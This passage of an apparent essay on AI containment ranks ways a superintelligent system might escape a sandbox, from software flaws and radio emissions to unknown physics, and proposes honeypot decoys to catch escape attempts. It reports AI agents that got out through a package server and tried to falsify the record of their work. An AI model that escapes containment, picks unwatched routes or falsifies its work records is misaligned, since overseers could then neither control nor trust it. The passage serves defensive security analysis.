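The record so far fits this argument. The attackers in ESET's study relied on USB drives, and OpenAI's agents relied on the package server. LeCun also blamed ordinary weaknesses for the July incidents, calling the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable" in an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

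LeCun is probably right about those sandboxes, but he also said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. Wijk and colleagues found the agents trying to falsify the record of their work, which nobody had asked them to do. Better sandboxes would have kept the agents off the internet without changing that behaviour, and a more capable system would look for a way out of a better sandbox too.

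Unknown physics makes up a larger share of the escape risk as ordinary failures become rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a system a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping over twenty years. A box with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 64% chance of failing in that time, so unknown physics would account for roughly one part in 6,400 of the risk. On these numbers, the owners should spend their money on software, locks and training. If they reduced the total risk to 1%, unknown physics would account for one part in a hundred. If the original guess were a hundred times too low, the risk from unknown physics alone would equal that entire 1%.

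Known physical signals, such as radio from an unshielded computer, are ordinary escape routes, so the argument that "physics comes last" does not justify putting off shielding.

The ranking also depends on a superintelligence finding the same things difficult as people do. Bird and Layzell's accidental radio receiver is a reason to doubt this, because their search did not favour designs that engineers would consider normal. A superintelligence might likewise find it easier to exploit an obscure property of its hardware than to persuade a suspicious guard.

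The risk of discovery could also change the order in which a system tries exits. If guards watch every software exit closely and nobody watches some physical effect, a patient system might prefer the physical route even though it is harder. Better defences would also lead a system to turn to exotic exits sooner, because fewer easy ones would remain if AI-written proofs removed most software flaws, as they might within a few years. Faster progress in AI could therefore shorten the time before exotic physics matters without making it any more likely that a usable effect exists.

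Owners can exploit a system's preference for easy exits by setting decoys. Security teams already use honeypots, which look like vulnerable computers but exist only to reveal intruders. A sealed environment could contain something similar, such as an apparently forgotten login that opens nothing and triggers an alarm. A system that used the login would reveal that it was trying to escape before it had tried anything more difficult. A system that recognised the decoy would avoid it, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the system would not try to escape.
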